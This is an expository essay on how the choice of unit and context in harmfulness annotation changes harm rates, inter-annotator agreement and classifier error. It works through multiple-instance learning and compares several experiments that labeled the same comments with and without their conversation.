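# Snippet versus full-context units of judgment in harmfulness labeling

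## What annotators judge and what they are shown

Harmfulness labeling means marking pieces of text as harmful or harmless, usually so that developers can train and test software to do the same at scale. The label depends on both the text and how much of the surrounding text the annotator has seen. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a comment that is hard to label without the one before it. On a Wikipedia discussion page, someone replied "Great argument!" to a comment containing the phrase "you're inherently stupid". The reply looks like praise on its own, but after the insult it is hard to read as anything except sarcasm. The paper calls the comment being judged the target and the comment it replies to the parent. Annotators who see both must still decide whether sarcasm in reply to an insult is harmful, a question that those who see only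 the target have no reason to consider.

### From policy to classifier

Harm labeling usually starts with a policy that defines what counts as harmful. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used a common one, which defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. Many annotators who apply this definition never see the discussion. Researchers then divide their material into items and give each item to several annotators. Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected three judgments per comment, and HateXplain, a hate speech dataset of about 20,000 texts, also has three per text.

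Dataset builders then merge the judgments into one label. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) compares how three datasets do this. HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus take a majority vote. Jigsaw, a collection of about 1.8 million texts, stores the share of annotators who called the text toxic, so four out of five gives a score of 0.8. The number of annotators per text in Jigsaw ranges from 3 to 4,936. A score of 0.33 can therefore come from one annotator out of three, while 100 out of 1,000 gives only 0.10.

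Finally, developers train a classifier on the texts and their aggregated labels. The training data usually includes no record of what the annotators had read or whether they felt they had read enough. Arhin and colleagues relabeled 100 texts from each dataset and found several they could not interpret with confidence. One HateXplain text reads "why Arabs lose wars", which could be a taunt or the title of an essay in military history. The original annotators had labeled it anyway. The new guidelines offered "undecided" as an option, but it was the majority label for at most three of the 100 texts from each dataset. Perhaps few texts are impossible to judge without context, or perhaps people would rather guess than abstain. Three to five annotators, all of whom co-wrote the study, are too few to determine which explanation is right.

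### Three separate choices

The word "context" gets used for three different design decisions.

The unit of judgment is the stretch of text that receives one harm label. It can be a phrase, a sentence, a comment, an AI system's reply or a whole conversation. The context shown is the surrounding text, or facts about the situation, that the annotator may read but does not label. A combining rule turns the labels on parts into a label on something larger. Under the any-part rule, a conversation is harmful if at least one of its parts is. A researcher could instead require a minimum share of harmful parts. Unlike the majority vote described above, which merges several people's labels for one item, a combining rule merges the labels of several items.

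The common designs differ in the first two choices:

| Design | Unit of judgment | Context shown | What "harmful" means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snippet alone | The comment or passage | None | The text is harmful on its face |
| Target with parent | The target comment | The comment it replies to, sometimes the thread's title | The target is harmful as a reply to that comment |
| Target with full thread | The target comment | The rest of the thread | The target is harmful as a turn in that discussion |
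| One label for the whole conversation | The conversation | Nothing outside it | There is harm in the exchange, location unspecified |

A label from the first design is a snippet judgment. The last two designs both produce full-context judgments, since the annotator has read everything, but their labels cover different amounts of text. For example, if one person in a thread posts threats and another politely asks them to stop, an annotator who has read the full thread can see that the polite request is harmless but the thread as a whole is not.

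Most experiments on "context" vary only the context annotators see and keep the unit they judge fixed. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had two groups of crowd workers label the same 250 Wikipedia comments, one comment at a time. One group saw each comment alone; the other also saw the parent comment and the title of the discussion. Nobody belonged to both groups, so nobody could label a comment "without context" while remembering the context. The aggregated label differed between the groups for about one comment in twenty (a label flip), because of either the added context or the different set of people. An experiment like this does not test the effect of labeling threads instead of comments.

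Showing annotators context also does not guarantee that they use it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues included more of the preceding comments in preliminary trials, workers tended to ignore the context completely. The team then reduced the context to the parent comment and title, and asked whether the parent was less, more or equally toxic, a question workers could not answer properly without reading the parent. So even if a dataset is documented as providing full-thread context, a fair number of its labels may be judgments of the snippet alone.

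### The older vocabulary of content analysis

Social scientists distinguished three kinds of unit in content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers, broadcasts and other material, long before anyone trained a toxicity classifier. Card, in *Content Analysis*, a lesson from a public health course at Simon Fraser University, credits the distinction to the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff. Sampling units are what researchers draw from the population, such as threads. Recording units are what they code, such as the comments in those threads. The context unit is the surrounding text that a coder may consult. In Card's example, the coder reads a paragraph and codes one sentence in it.

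The recording unit is the same thing as the unit of judgment. The context unit is nearly the same as the context shown, except that content analysts count the recording unit as part of it. *Analyzing Media Messages*, a textbook by Riffe, Lacy and Fico, therefore says the context unit can be the same size as the recording unit or larger, but never smaller. One of its examples is a study of how often callers to a program on the American channel C-SPAN raised new political ideas. An idea is new only relative to what earlier callers said, so the context unit had to be the entire program. Replies in a comment thread pose much the same problem.

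The textbook also notes that researchers can combine recording units later but cannot break them into smaller ones. If coders have marked each act in a television drama as aggressive or not, a computer can count the aggressive acts per program, but it cannot recover the acts from a label on the whole program. This seems to favor labeling small units and combining the labels afterwards, but some harm lies in a sequence, such as a string of innocuous questions that add up to a dangerous request. If annotators judge each question alone, they will label none of them harmful, so the any-part rule will not label the sequence harmful either.

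Card defines the context unit as whatever the coder is allowed to read, while *Cortex* (2026), a paper on software for content analysis, defines it as the segment best sized for grasping the exact meaning of the recording unit. A parent comment can meet the first definition but not the second if the insult that explains a reply is four comments further up. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) warns that an oversized context unit full of extraneous material can mislead both human and machine annotators, and suggests a targeted summary as one solution. *Cortex* recommends testing both the recording and context units on small samples first, which is probably good advice.

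### Dataset practice up to 2020

Annotators for most early toxicity datasets saw only the snippet they were labeling. Pavlopoulos and colleagues listed the ten public toxicity datasets they knew of in 2020, and annotators were shown any context for only three of them.

Each of the three datasets had limits. Gao and Huang's annotators considered the article's title and the preceding comments when they labeled 1,528 Fox News comments, but the comments came from threads under just ten articles, and most had a single annotator. Mubarak and colleagues' annotators labeled 31,633 Arabic comments from Aljazeera and saw the article's title but no parent comments. The largest dataset held 1.6 million comments from the Greek site Gazzetta and used professional moderators' decisions as labels. The moderators followed entire threads, but the released data included neither the threads nor the plain text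 of the comments.

In English, 1,528 comments had context-aware labels, while more than 2.2 million were labeled as snippets without context. No dataset offered the raw text of target comments and their parents with usable links between them, so developers could not have used public data to train a classifier on replies together with the comments they answered.

### Measures of agreement

Researchers judge a labeling design partly by inter-annotator agreement, meaning how often annotators give the same item the same label. Percent agreement is the plain version: the number of items on which two annotators match, divided by the number of items. Two people labeling at random would also match fairly often, so most studies report a coefficient that corrects for chance. For unordered labels such as harmful and harmless, the usual coefficients share one formula,

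$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

where $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values are worse than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they define chance.

A small example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows the differences. Two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1. Suppose 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless. Meg labels two items harmful and Owen labels four. They agree on six items, five harmless and one harmful. Krippendorff computes only alpha for these data; the other values in the table come from applying the other definitions to the same ten items.

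| Measure | How it sets expected agreement | $A_e$ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percent agreement | No correction | none | 0.60 |
| Free-marginal kappa | One divided by the number of available labels | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Cohen's kappa | Chance of a match if each annotator keeps their own label frequencies | 0.56 | 0.091 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Chance that two labels drawn from everyone's pooled labels match | 0.58 | 0.048 |
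| Krippendorff's alpha | The same draw, without putting the first label back | 0.558 | 0.095 |

Sixty percent agreement is poor after any correction for chance. When most items are harmless, two annotators can often agree by calling nearly everything harmless, so the agreement expected by chance depends heavily on prevalence, the share of items labeled harmful.

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa takes any number, if each item has the same number of judgments. Alpha also takes any number and tolerates gaps, which suits crowdsourced data where different people label different items. Krippendorff defines alpha as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which reduces to the shared formula for unordered labels. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, James (2026) equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when two annotators label everything. That is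 not quite right, although the two values in the table are close. If Meg and Owen produced the same pattern over a thousand items, Cohen's kappa would stay at 0.091 and alpha would fall to 0.048, the value of Fleiss' kappa. This fits *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), where alpha for two observers approaches Scott's pi, the two-person coefficient that Fleiss generalized.

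Hayes and Krippendorff criticize Cohen's kappa more sharply, arguing that it can reward annotators for using labels at different rates. Owen uses the harmful label twice as often as Meg, which lowers the expected agreement and makes their kappa higher than if two equally strict annotators had produced the same six matches. Hayes and Krippendorff also object to Bennett's S, the two-annotator form of free-marginal kappa, because unused labels inflate it. Adding an "undecided" button that Meg and Owen never press would double their S from 0.20 to 0.40.

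Card gives Krippendorff's conventional thresholds as 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. James notes that no set of cutoffs is universally accepted and that scores from different coefficients are not always comparable. Hayes and Krippendorff also require the units to be independent of each other. Twenty replies from one thread hardly meet this condition when the annotators have read the whole thread, because one misreading of the opening comment could skew all twenty labels.

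### Measures of classifier performance

Three measures describe how well a classifier reproduces the human labels:

- Precision is the share of the items flagged by the classifier that humans labeled harmful.
- Recall is the share of the items humans labeled harmful that the classifier flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, and it is low whenever either one is low.

F1 can also measure agreement when annotators highlight passages instead of labeling whole items. James describes treating one annotator's highlights as the prediction and the other's as the correct answer.

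All three measures treat the aggregated human label as the truth, so replacing snippet judgments with full-context judgments in the test set can change a classifier's scores even if the classifier stays the same. Pavlopoulos and colleagues scored every classifier in their tests against labels made with context, which they assumed were more reliable.

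## How the unit changes harm rates, errors and agreement by arithmetic alone

Changing the unit of judgment changes the harm rate even if nobody changes their mind about a single message. Suppose 1% of the messages on a chat service are harmful and every conversation has 50 messages. Under the any-part rule, a conversation is harmless only if all 50 messages are. If harm in one message makes harm in the others neither more nor less likely, the probability of 50 harmless messages is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 0.61, so about 39% of conversations are harmful. For $n$ independent messages, each with probability $p$ of being harmful, the prevalence among conversations is

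$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The same formula covers the chunks of a long document or the messages of one user.

The unit of judgment also changes error rates. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages will flag at least one message in about 22% of harmless 50-message conversations. Veterinarians have the same problem when they call a herd infected because one animal tested positive. As *Serological Patterns of Brucellosis, Leptospirosis and Q Fever in Bos indicus Cattle* explains, the chance of correctly clearing a healthy herd depends only on the test's accuracy on healthy animals and the number of animals tested, and it falls as that number grows.

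Missed messages do less damage, as *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) points out. If the same classifier catches 80% of harmful messages, it will flag a conversation with one harmful message about 84% of the time, because a false alarm on another message sometimes makes up for the miss. With three harmful messages, it will flag the conversation more than 99% of the time.

A stricter combining rule reduces false alarms but misses more harmful conversations. If a conversation needs two flagged messages to count as harmful, the false alarm rate in the example drops from 22% to under 3%, but the classifier catches only 18% of the conversations with a single harmful message. *DeTox-Fed* (2026), a study of toxicity on decentralized social networks, uses a compromise in which a toxic opening post is enough to make a conversation toxic, but toxic replies must reach both a minimum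 number and a minimum share.

### Clustered harm and clustered errors

Harmful messages are rarely independent of one another, because insults provoke more insults. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) analyzed 1.25 million news comments labeled by crowd workers and found that replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments. On the software platform GitHub, 53% of the 202 toxic conversations in *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025) contained more than one toxic comment.

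Clustering lowers the share of harmful conversations because the same harmful messages fall in fewer of them. At a 1% message rate, a thousand 50-message conversations contain 500 harmful messages, which could fall in several ways:

| Pattern | Harmful messages per harmful conversation | Share of conversations harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never two in the same conversation | 1 | 50% |
| Independent | 1.3 | 39% |
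| Bursts averaging five | 5 | 10% |
| Conversations harmful from start to finish | 50 | 1% |

The message rate alone therefore puts the conversation rate anywhere between 1% and 50%.

*TAF-MED* (2026) tested language models in 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. The models' replies were unsafe 26% of the time at the first turn, 63% at the second and 53% at the third. About 71% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply, compared with the 87% expected if the turns were independent. Part of the gap probably comes from pooling very different models. Among conversations that began safely, the share that later turned unsafe ranged from 24% for one model to 96% for another.

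Conversation length affects the harm rate at least as much as clustering does. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues, 2022) applied the any-part rule to 85,389 Twitter conversations, using an automatic toxicity scorer. The scorer marked 11% of tweets as toxic, and 23% of conversations had at least one toxic tweet. The conversation rate was only about double the tweet rate because 81% of the conversations had just two tweets. If 11% of tweets were toxic independently of one another, nearly every 50-tweet conversation would contain a toxic tweet. Comparing conversation-level harm rates between two platforms is therefore close to meaningless without knowing how long their conversations are.

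False alarms also cluster within conversations. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) built a model that marks the user turns pushing a conversation toward an unsafe outcome. On 587 harmless conversations designed to look risky, it wrongly marked 19.8% of 3,683 turns. With an average of 6.3 turns per conversation, about 75% of the conversations would have had a wrongly marked turn if the errors were independent, but only 42% did. The model's separate verdict on the whole conversation was wrong for 20%. This lower rate may partly come from the threshold, which the team chose to limit false alarms on whole conversations.

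An average false alarm rate can also hide how errors vary with a message's place in the conversation. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku's false alarm rate rose with depth. A developer who measured that rate only on opening comments would underestimate it for long threads.

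### Why kappa moves with prevalence

Agreement between annotators also changes with the unit, because the unit changes prevalence. Take two annotators who each recognize 80% of harmful items (their sensitivity) and correctly pass 98% of harmless ones (their specificity). Assume they make their mistakes independently. If $\pi$ is the prevalence and $q$ is the share of items each annotator flags, Cohen's kappa works out to

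$$\kappa=\frac{\pi(1-\pi)\,(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

| | 1.5% of items harmful | 30% of items harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share each annotator flags | 3.2% | 25.4% |
| Observed agreement | 95.7% | 87.7% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 93.9% | 62.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.67 |

The annotators are equally skilled in both columns. At 1.5% prevalence, 15 of 1,000 items are harmful. Each annotator correctly flags 12 of them and wrongly flags about 20 harmless ones. The two rarely wrongly flag the same item, so most of one annotator's flags have no match in the other's. At 30% prevalence, each annotator correctly flags 240 items and wrongly flags only 14.

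A change of unit can easily produce a jump of this size. If 1.5% of messages are independently harmful, about 30% of 24-message conversations are harmful under the any-part rule. Annotators who were equally accurate on messages and conversations would then have a kappa of 0.29 on messages and 0.67 on conversations, so the increase does not by itself show that reading the whole conversation helps people agree. Deriving the conversation labels from each annotator's message labels would instead give a kappa of about 0.22, because false alarms on individual messages accumulate. Comparing agreement across units therefore requires knowing the prevalence at each unit and how the labels were produced.

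Statisticians disagree about whether a different coefficient would help. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, show two tables that both have 85% agreement but have kappas of 0.70 and 0.32. They recommend the B-statistic, and find that Gwet's AC1 is also steadier than kappa when prevalence is extreme. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that for a fixed level of agreement, AC1 rises as one label becomes rarer, whereas kappa falls. For the two annotators above, AC1 is 0.95 at 1.5% prevalence and 0.80 at 30%. Two people who each flagged 3.2% of messages at random would have an AC1 of 0.93. That seems a strong reason not to use AC1 for rare harms, at least not alone.

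*A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (Thompson and Walter, 1988) advises running reliability studies where prevalence resembles that of the setting in which people will use the measure. This is hard to do with harm datasets, because builders often add harmful items to have enough of them. Publishing the full table of matching and mismatching labels takes little work and lets readers calculate any agreement coefficient they like.

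### When the any-part rule gives the wrong answer

So far the any-part rule has been correct by definition, but people who read a whole conversation do not always follow it. They may judge a conversation harmless even though one part was labeled harmful on its own, or harmful even though no part was.

Surrounding text can show that a harmful-looking part is harmless. Suppose Dana tells her friend Priya that she ate the last slice of Priya's birthday cake. Priya replies, "Sleep with one eye open." Dana says it was worth it and asks what time dinner is. An annotator who sees only Priya's message may reasonably label it a threat, and the whole conversation is then labeled harmful under the any-part rule. The same thing happens when someone quotes a slur to report it or repeats a false claim to rebut it.

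Parts that are harmless alone can also be harmful together, as with the string of innocuous questions earlier. Suppose a stranger sends a woman three messages in one evening: "Nice red coat today", "You took the later bus" and "Your kitchen light is still on". A colleague or a neighbor could innocently send any one of them, but together they show her that someone is following her.

Labeling each message in context repairs much of this. An annotator who has read about the cake will pass Priya's reply, and one who has read the first two messages about the coat and the bus can mark the third as harmful. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companion chatbots, uses a version of this method to create training data. An automatic judge labels a conversation unsafe and cites the offending replies. The researchers then keep the conversation up to and including the first cited reply as an unsafe example,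 and the same conversation without that reply as a safe one. This works if the harm has an identifiable starting point. With the stranger's messages, annotators could reasonably disagree about whether the harm starts at the second message or the third.

### Multiple-instance learning

Machine learning researchers study the relation between part labels and whole labels under the name multiple-instance learning. The whole is a "bag", its parts are "instances", and the training data has labels only for the bags. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, a survey of the field, describe two kinds of assumption about how the labels are related. The standard assumption is the any-part rule. With 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the label $Y$ of a bag is the largest of its instance labels:

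$$Y=\max(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

The collective assumption covers all cases where more than one instance determines the label. A picture of a beach needs both sand and water, since sand alone could be a desert and water alone could be the sea. Similarly, a traffic jam needs many cars. The stranger's messages also fall under this assumption. The birthday cake conversation breaks the standard assumption in another way, because a harmless bag contains an instance that looks harmful alone.

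If the standard assumption holds, a developer can in principle train a message classifier from conversation labels. The crudest method, which *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning* (2017) calls SimpleMIL, copies the bag's label to every instance in it. In the opening example, where 1% of messages are harmful and each conversation has 50 messages, only about one in 40 of the messages given the label "harmful" this way would be harmful. Better methods are designed to identify which instances are responsible for the bag's label.

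Accuracy at one level is also a poor guide to accuracy at the other. Carbonneau and colleagues give an extreme case in which a classifier mislabels 1% of the instances in every harmless bag. It labels 99% of those instances correctly but none of those bags. If the same number of errors were spread at random across bags of 100 instances each, it would label about 37% of the bags correctly. The survey concludes that the best classifier for bags is rarely the best for instances.

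### The error floor of a snippet-only classifier

A classifier that sees only the snippet has a limit that no amount of training removes. If the same text is harmful in some conversations and harmless in others, the classifier must still give it the same label every time. Let $P$ be the chance that a text is harmful in context. Labeling it harmful is wrong with probability $1-P$, and labeling it harmless is wrong with probability $P$, so the best the classifier can do is the smaller of the two. Averaging over all the texts it receives gives the lowest possible error rate:

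$$\text{error floor}=\text{average of }\min(P,\,1-P)$$

This is a case of the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) credits the formula to a 1968 paper by Cover.

Consider 1,000 invented comments, including the sarcastic "Great argument!" from the Wikipedia example:

| Text | Comments | Harmful in context | $P$ | Best label | Errors |
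| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Great argument!" | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | Harmless | 20 |
| "I know where you live" | 50 | 30 | 0.6 | Harmful | 20 |
| Texts harmful in any context | 20 | 20 | 1 | Harmful | 0 |
| Texts harmless in any context | 830 | 0 | 0 | Harmless | 0 |

The best possible classifier makes 40 errors in 1,000 comments, an error rate of 4%. Only 70 of the comments are harmful, though, and it misses 20 of them and wrongly flags 20 others, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 71%. A test set of snippet judgments with one consistent label per text would not reveal these errors, because the classifier could score 100% on it and still be wrong about the same 40 comments in context.

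Measuring the floor on real data is difficult because most comments longer than a few words appear only once. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes, for classification in general, estimating $P$ for each item directly, for example from the share of annotators who chose each label. Ushio and colleagues warn that this goes wrong if annotators worked under different viewing conditions. In their example, annotators labeled images that had been shrunk and were harder to recognize, and the estimated floor came out higher than the error rate of an existing classifier. Harm labels have a similar problem, because votes from people who saw only "Great argument!" show how unsure they were, which need not match how often the phrase is sarcastic in real threads.

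Small numbers of annotators add a bias in the other direction. If a text is harmful exactly half the time, its true contribution to the floor is 0.5. But three votes can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so the estimate averages 0.25.

In the study by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, the workers who saw no context were in effect a snippet-only classifier. Judging by the label flips in that study, the floor is probably no higher than about 5% for similar Wikipedia comments with equally little context.

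## Experiments that label the same comments with and without the conversation

At least five research teams have collected harm labels for the same comments shown alone and with part of the conversation. In the four experiments where the count is known, between 5% and 38% of the labels changed. The share of harmful labels fell in two of the five experiments and rose in three. Most of the differences between the experiments come from how the teams chose their comments, who labeled them and what the teams asked the labelers.

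### Experiments in which harm labels fell

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, ran the best-controlled of the five experiments. They started from a public dataset of about 100,000 tweets that other researchers had labeled one tweet at a time, and kept 8,018 that were still online and had at least one earlier tweet in the thread. Crowd workers read each tweet with the preceding thread and marked it abusive or not. About three months later, workers from the same pool labeled the same tweets without the thread. In each round, three native English speakers judged each tweet, and the majority vote determined the label. The majority labeled 18.4% of the tweets abusive when they saw them alone and 10.0% when they saw the thread.

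Much of the fall involved tweets with swearing. In one thread, a user writes a profanity-filled tweet about planning to phone someone who hasn't answered an email and ask whether they are ignoring it. Another user replies, "I'm fucking hanging up now." The reply reads as a joke in the thread but as an angry end to a phone call on its own. The team measured the link between profanity and the abusive label with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two yes-or-no properties are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. It was 0.77 for tweets seen alone and 0.39 for tweets seen in their threads. Workers who saw only the tweet were labeling it largely by whether it contained swear words.

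Workers who saw the thread also labeled fewer tweets abusive when the thread was longer. They labeled 12% abusive with one earlier tweet, 10% with two to five and 6% with more than five. But the tweets in longer threads were already milder. Workers who saw them alone labeled 20%, 18% and 14% abusive, so showing the thread lowered the share by about eight percentage points in each group. Only an experiment that showed different amounts of the same thread could separate the effect of reading more from the mildness of the tweets.

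In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) counted 1,070 tweets in the same data whose label changed. That is 13.3% of the total, although the paper reports 12%. The totals for each round imply that about 870 tweets went from abusive to not abusive and about 200 went the other way.

The second fall was in news comments, reported in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021). The study randomly drew 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news sites. The original raters had seen each post alone, while five new raters per post also saw the parent comment. With the parent shown, the share of raters who called a post toxic fell for 24.3% of posts, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. In one post, a user asks, "Do all Chinese look alike to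 you?" and accuses another user of bigotry. Of the raters who saw this post alone, 70% called it toxic, but none of those who also saw the parent did. The parent complained that "they" had ruined their own country and were now coming to do the same here.

After the team reduced the scores to toxic or not toxic, 94.7% of posts kept their label. Yue and Vance, who reused these labels, reported that 7.2% of posts were toxic according to the original raters and 1.2% according to the raters who saw the parent. The two results are slightly inconsistent, because a net fall of 6.0 points requires at least 6.0% of labels to change, and only 5.3% did. The teams probably used different thresholds for toxicity.

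The number of raters also affects how many comments are labeled toxic. Yue and Vance call a comment toxic if at least half of its raters do. They find that most comments in the archive had four original raters (the earlier team says ten), so two votes were enough, whereas a panel of five needs three. If each rater has a 30% chance of calling a borderline comment toxic, four raters will label it toxic 35% of the time and five raters only 16%. Some of the drop from 7.2% to 1.2% may therefore be due to the number of raters rather than the parent. But scores fell two and a half times as often as they rose, so the direction of the change is probably right.

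In the news comment study by Xenos and colleagues, raters who saw the parent comment found less toxicity. The paper mistakenly calls this result consistent with the Wikipedia study by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, in which the toxic share rose with context. The shorter workshop version, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos (2021), *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection*, contains the same mistake. This is probably one reason later papers cite the news comment study both as evidence that context raises toxicity labels and as evidence that it lowers them.

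### Experiments in which harm labels rose

In the Wikipedia study, workers who saw only the comments labeled 11 of 250 toxic (4.4%), and workers who also saw the parent comment and the discussion title labeled 16 toxic (6.4%). Nine comments became toxic in context and four stopped being toxic. One of the nine contained the line "Pigs Are People Too", which looks odd but harmless without the question it answers, "But what if the user is a lesbian?" Pavlopoulos and colleagues report a statistically significant increase, but the 13 label changes are weak evidence of an increase. If changes were equally likely in both directions, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would happen about 27% of the time.

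The team also had workers label two larger sets of 10,000 random comments each, one without context and the other with the parent comment and title. They labeled 0.6% of the first set toxic and 1.5% of the second, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two sets contained different comments, so it is impossible to count the comments whose labels changed with context.

A more worrying difference is that workers who saw no context called 4.4% of the comments toxic in the small experiment and 0.6% in the large one, though both experiments used random Wikipedia comments with the same limits on length and depth in the thread. At the lower rate, workers would call one or two of 250 comments toxic instead of 11. The most obvious possible cause is the choice of workers, with 23 labeling the small set without context and 286 labeling the large one. Whatever the cause, it had a bigger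 effect, about sevenfold, than the parent comment did in either experiment.

Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, used Reddit comments and three labels: hate, counter-hate (challenging hate or calling it out) and neutral. They searched for comments containing terms from lists of hate words, then paired each one with the comment it answered and with its own replies. This gave 6,846 pairs, each made up of a parent comment and the reply to be labeled, called the target. One group of workers had to read the parent before a button revealed the target. A second group, made up of different workers, saw only the target. The team discarded the labels of the workers with the lowest estimated competence.

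The label changed for 38.3% of the target comments. For example, workers who saw only the reply "A brick is more effective" called it neutral, while those who also saw the parent comment, which said that a woman needed to be hit in the face with a chair, called it hate.

The paper describes these changes backwards. It says that 34.2% of the hate comments and 55.1% of the counter-hate comments became neutral when annotators saw the parent. In the source table, each row is a label given *with* the parent and adds up to 100%. The 34.2% is therefore the share of comments labeled hate with the parent that had been labeled neutral without it.

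Their other numbers confirm that the table is right and the text is wrong. With the parent shown, 28% of targets were hate, 23% counter-hate and 49% neutral. Weighting the rows by these shares gives a change in about 38% of labels, as reported. For the text to be right, about four in five targets would have to be counter-hate when seen alone, and more than 60% of labels would have to change. The table also implies the shares without the parent:

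| Label | Target seen alone | Target seen with parent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 25% | 28% |
| Counter-hate | 12% | 23% |
| Neutral | 63% | 49% |

Seeing the parent mostly moved comments out of the neutral category. Counter-hate labels nearly doubled, while hate labels rose only slightly. If the only choices had been hate and not hate, about 21% of labels would have changed instead of 38.3%.

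Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023), in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, collected 1,500 Reddit comments that moderators had removed. Each was a direct response to a post, and the context was the post's title and image. Separate groups of workers judged the comments with and without this context. With context, the share of comments that a majority called toxic rose from 28.1% to 31.1%, and the share of individual judgments that were toxic rose from 33.5% to 37.9%. The paper reports the difference in majority labels as significant but gives a p-value above 0.05, which would mean it was not.

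This increase is probably weak evidence about the comments, because the unit of judgment changed along with the context shown. The team asked workers who saw the title and image whether the sample *as a whole* was toxic, and then which part was. Workers marked only the title or image as toxic in 15.7% of the toxic judgments, and the comment itself in 81.2%. Judgments that marked the comment itself make up about 31% of all judgments made in context, slightly lower than the 33.5% for comments seen alone.

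### The results side by side

The table gives the share of items labeled harmful in each condition. For the Reddit pairs, "harmful" means hate.

| Study | Comments | Context shown | Annotators in the two conditions | Harmful alone | Harmful in context | Labels changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets still online | Preceding thread | Same pool, three months apart | 18.4% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
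| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 random news comments | Parent | Original raters, then a new panel | 7.2% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, small set | 250 random Wikipedia comments | Parent and title | Separate groups | 4.4% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, large sets | 10,000 random Wikipedia comments per condition | Parent and title | Larger groups, overlap allowed | 0.6% | 1.5% | Unknown, different comments |
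| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit pairs found by keyword | Parent | Separate groups | 25% | 28% | 38.3% of three-way labels |
| Madhyastha and colleagues | 1,500 Reddit comments removed by moderators | Title and image of the post | Separate groups | 28.1% | 31.1% | Not reported |

### Why the direction differs

*Graphically Speaking* (2025), a paper on detecting abuse in conversations, still presents the Wikipedia and Twitter results as opposite findings. Menini and colleagues were also surprised by the contrast, and pointed to the differences in platform and context and to the small number of Wikipedia comments.

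Sampling probably explains a good part of it. Context can remove a harmful label only from a comment that looks harmful alone, so a sample with many such comments has more room for harmful labels to fall and less room for them to rise. In the dataset behind the Twitter experiment, 32% of the original tweets were labeled hateful or abusive, which is surely far more than in a random sample of Twitter. In the large Wikipedia set that workers labeled without context, only 0.6% of comments were labeled toxic, so context could have lowered the toxic share by at most 0.6 points.

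The Reddit pairs show the reverse effect. Yu and colleagues included replies to comments that contained hate words, so they gathered many target comments that contain nothing hateful but agree with, or object to, something hateful. Such comments look neutral alone, which helps explain why so many labels changed. Context-sensitive comments are rare in random samples, but researchers can search for them. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict which posts were context-sensitive, and the 250 posts it ranked highest contained clearly more of them than 250 random posts.

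The toxic share does not always rise in a random sample, however, since it fell for the news comments, which were also randomly sampled. The platform may matter. Friends swear at each other on Twitter, and knowing that they are friends removes the offense. Editors arguing on Wikipedia are more likely to be strangers who are expected to stay civil, so their hostility may more often be sarcasm that readers can recognize only by seeing the parent comment. This is plausible, but none of the experiments tested it.

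Missing tweets could have exaggerated the fall on Twitter. Menini and colleagues could still retrieve 55% of the tweets labeled harmless but only 39% of those labeled hateful or abusive. Some of the others were gone because users had deleted them or Twitter had suspended the accounts. If the worst tweets were the most likely to disappear, an unusually large share of the remaining "abusive" tweets were jokes and friendly swearing, which people tend to label harmless once they see the context. The effect might be smaller on a platform that labels tweets before anyone removes them.

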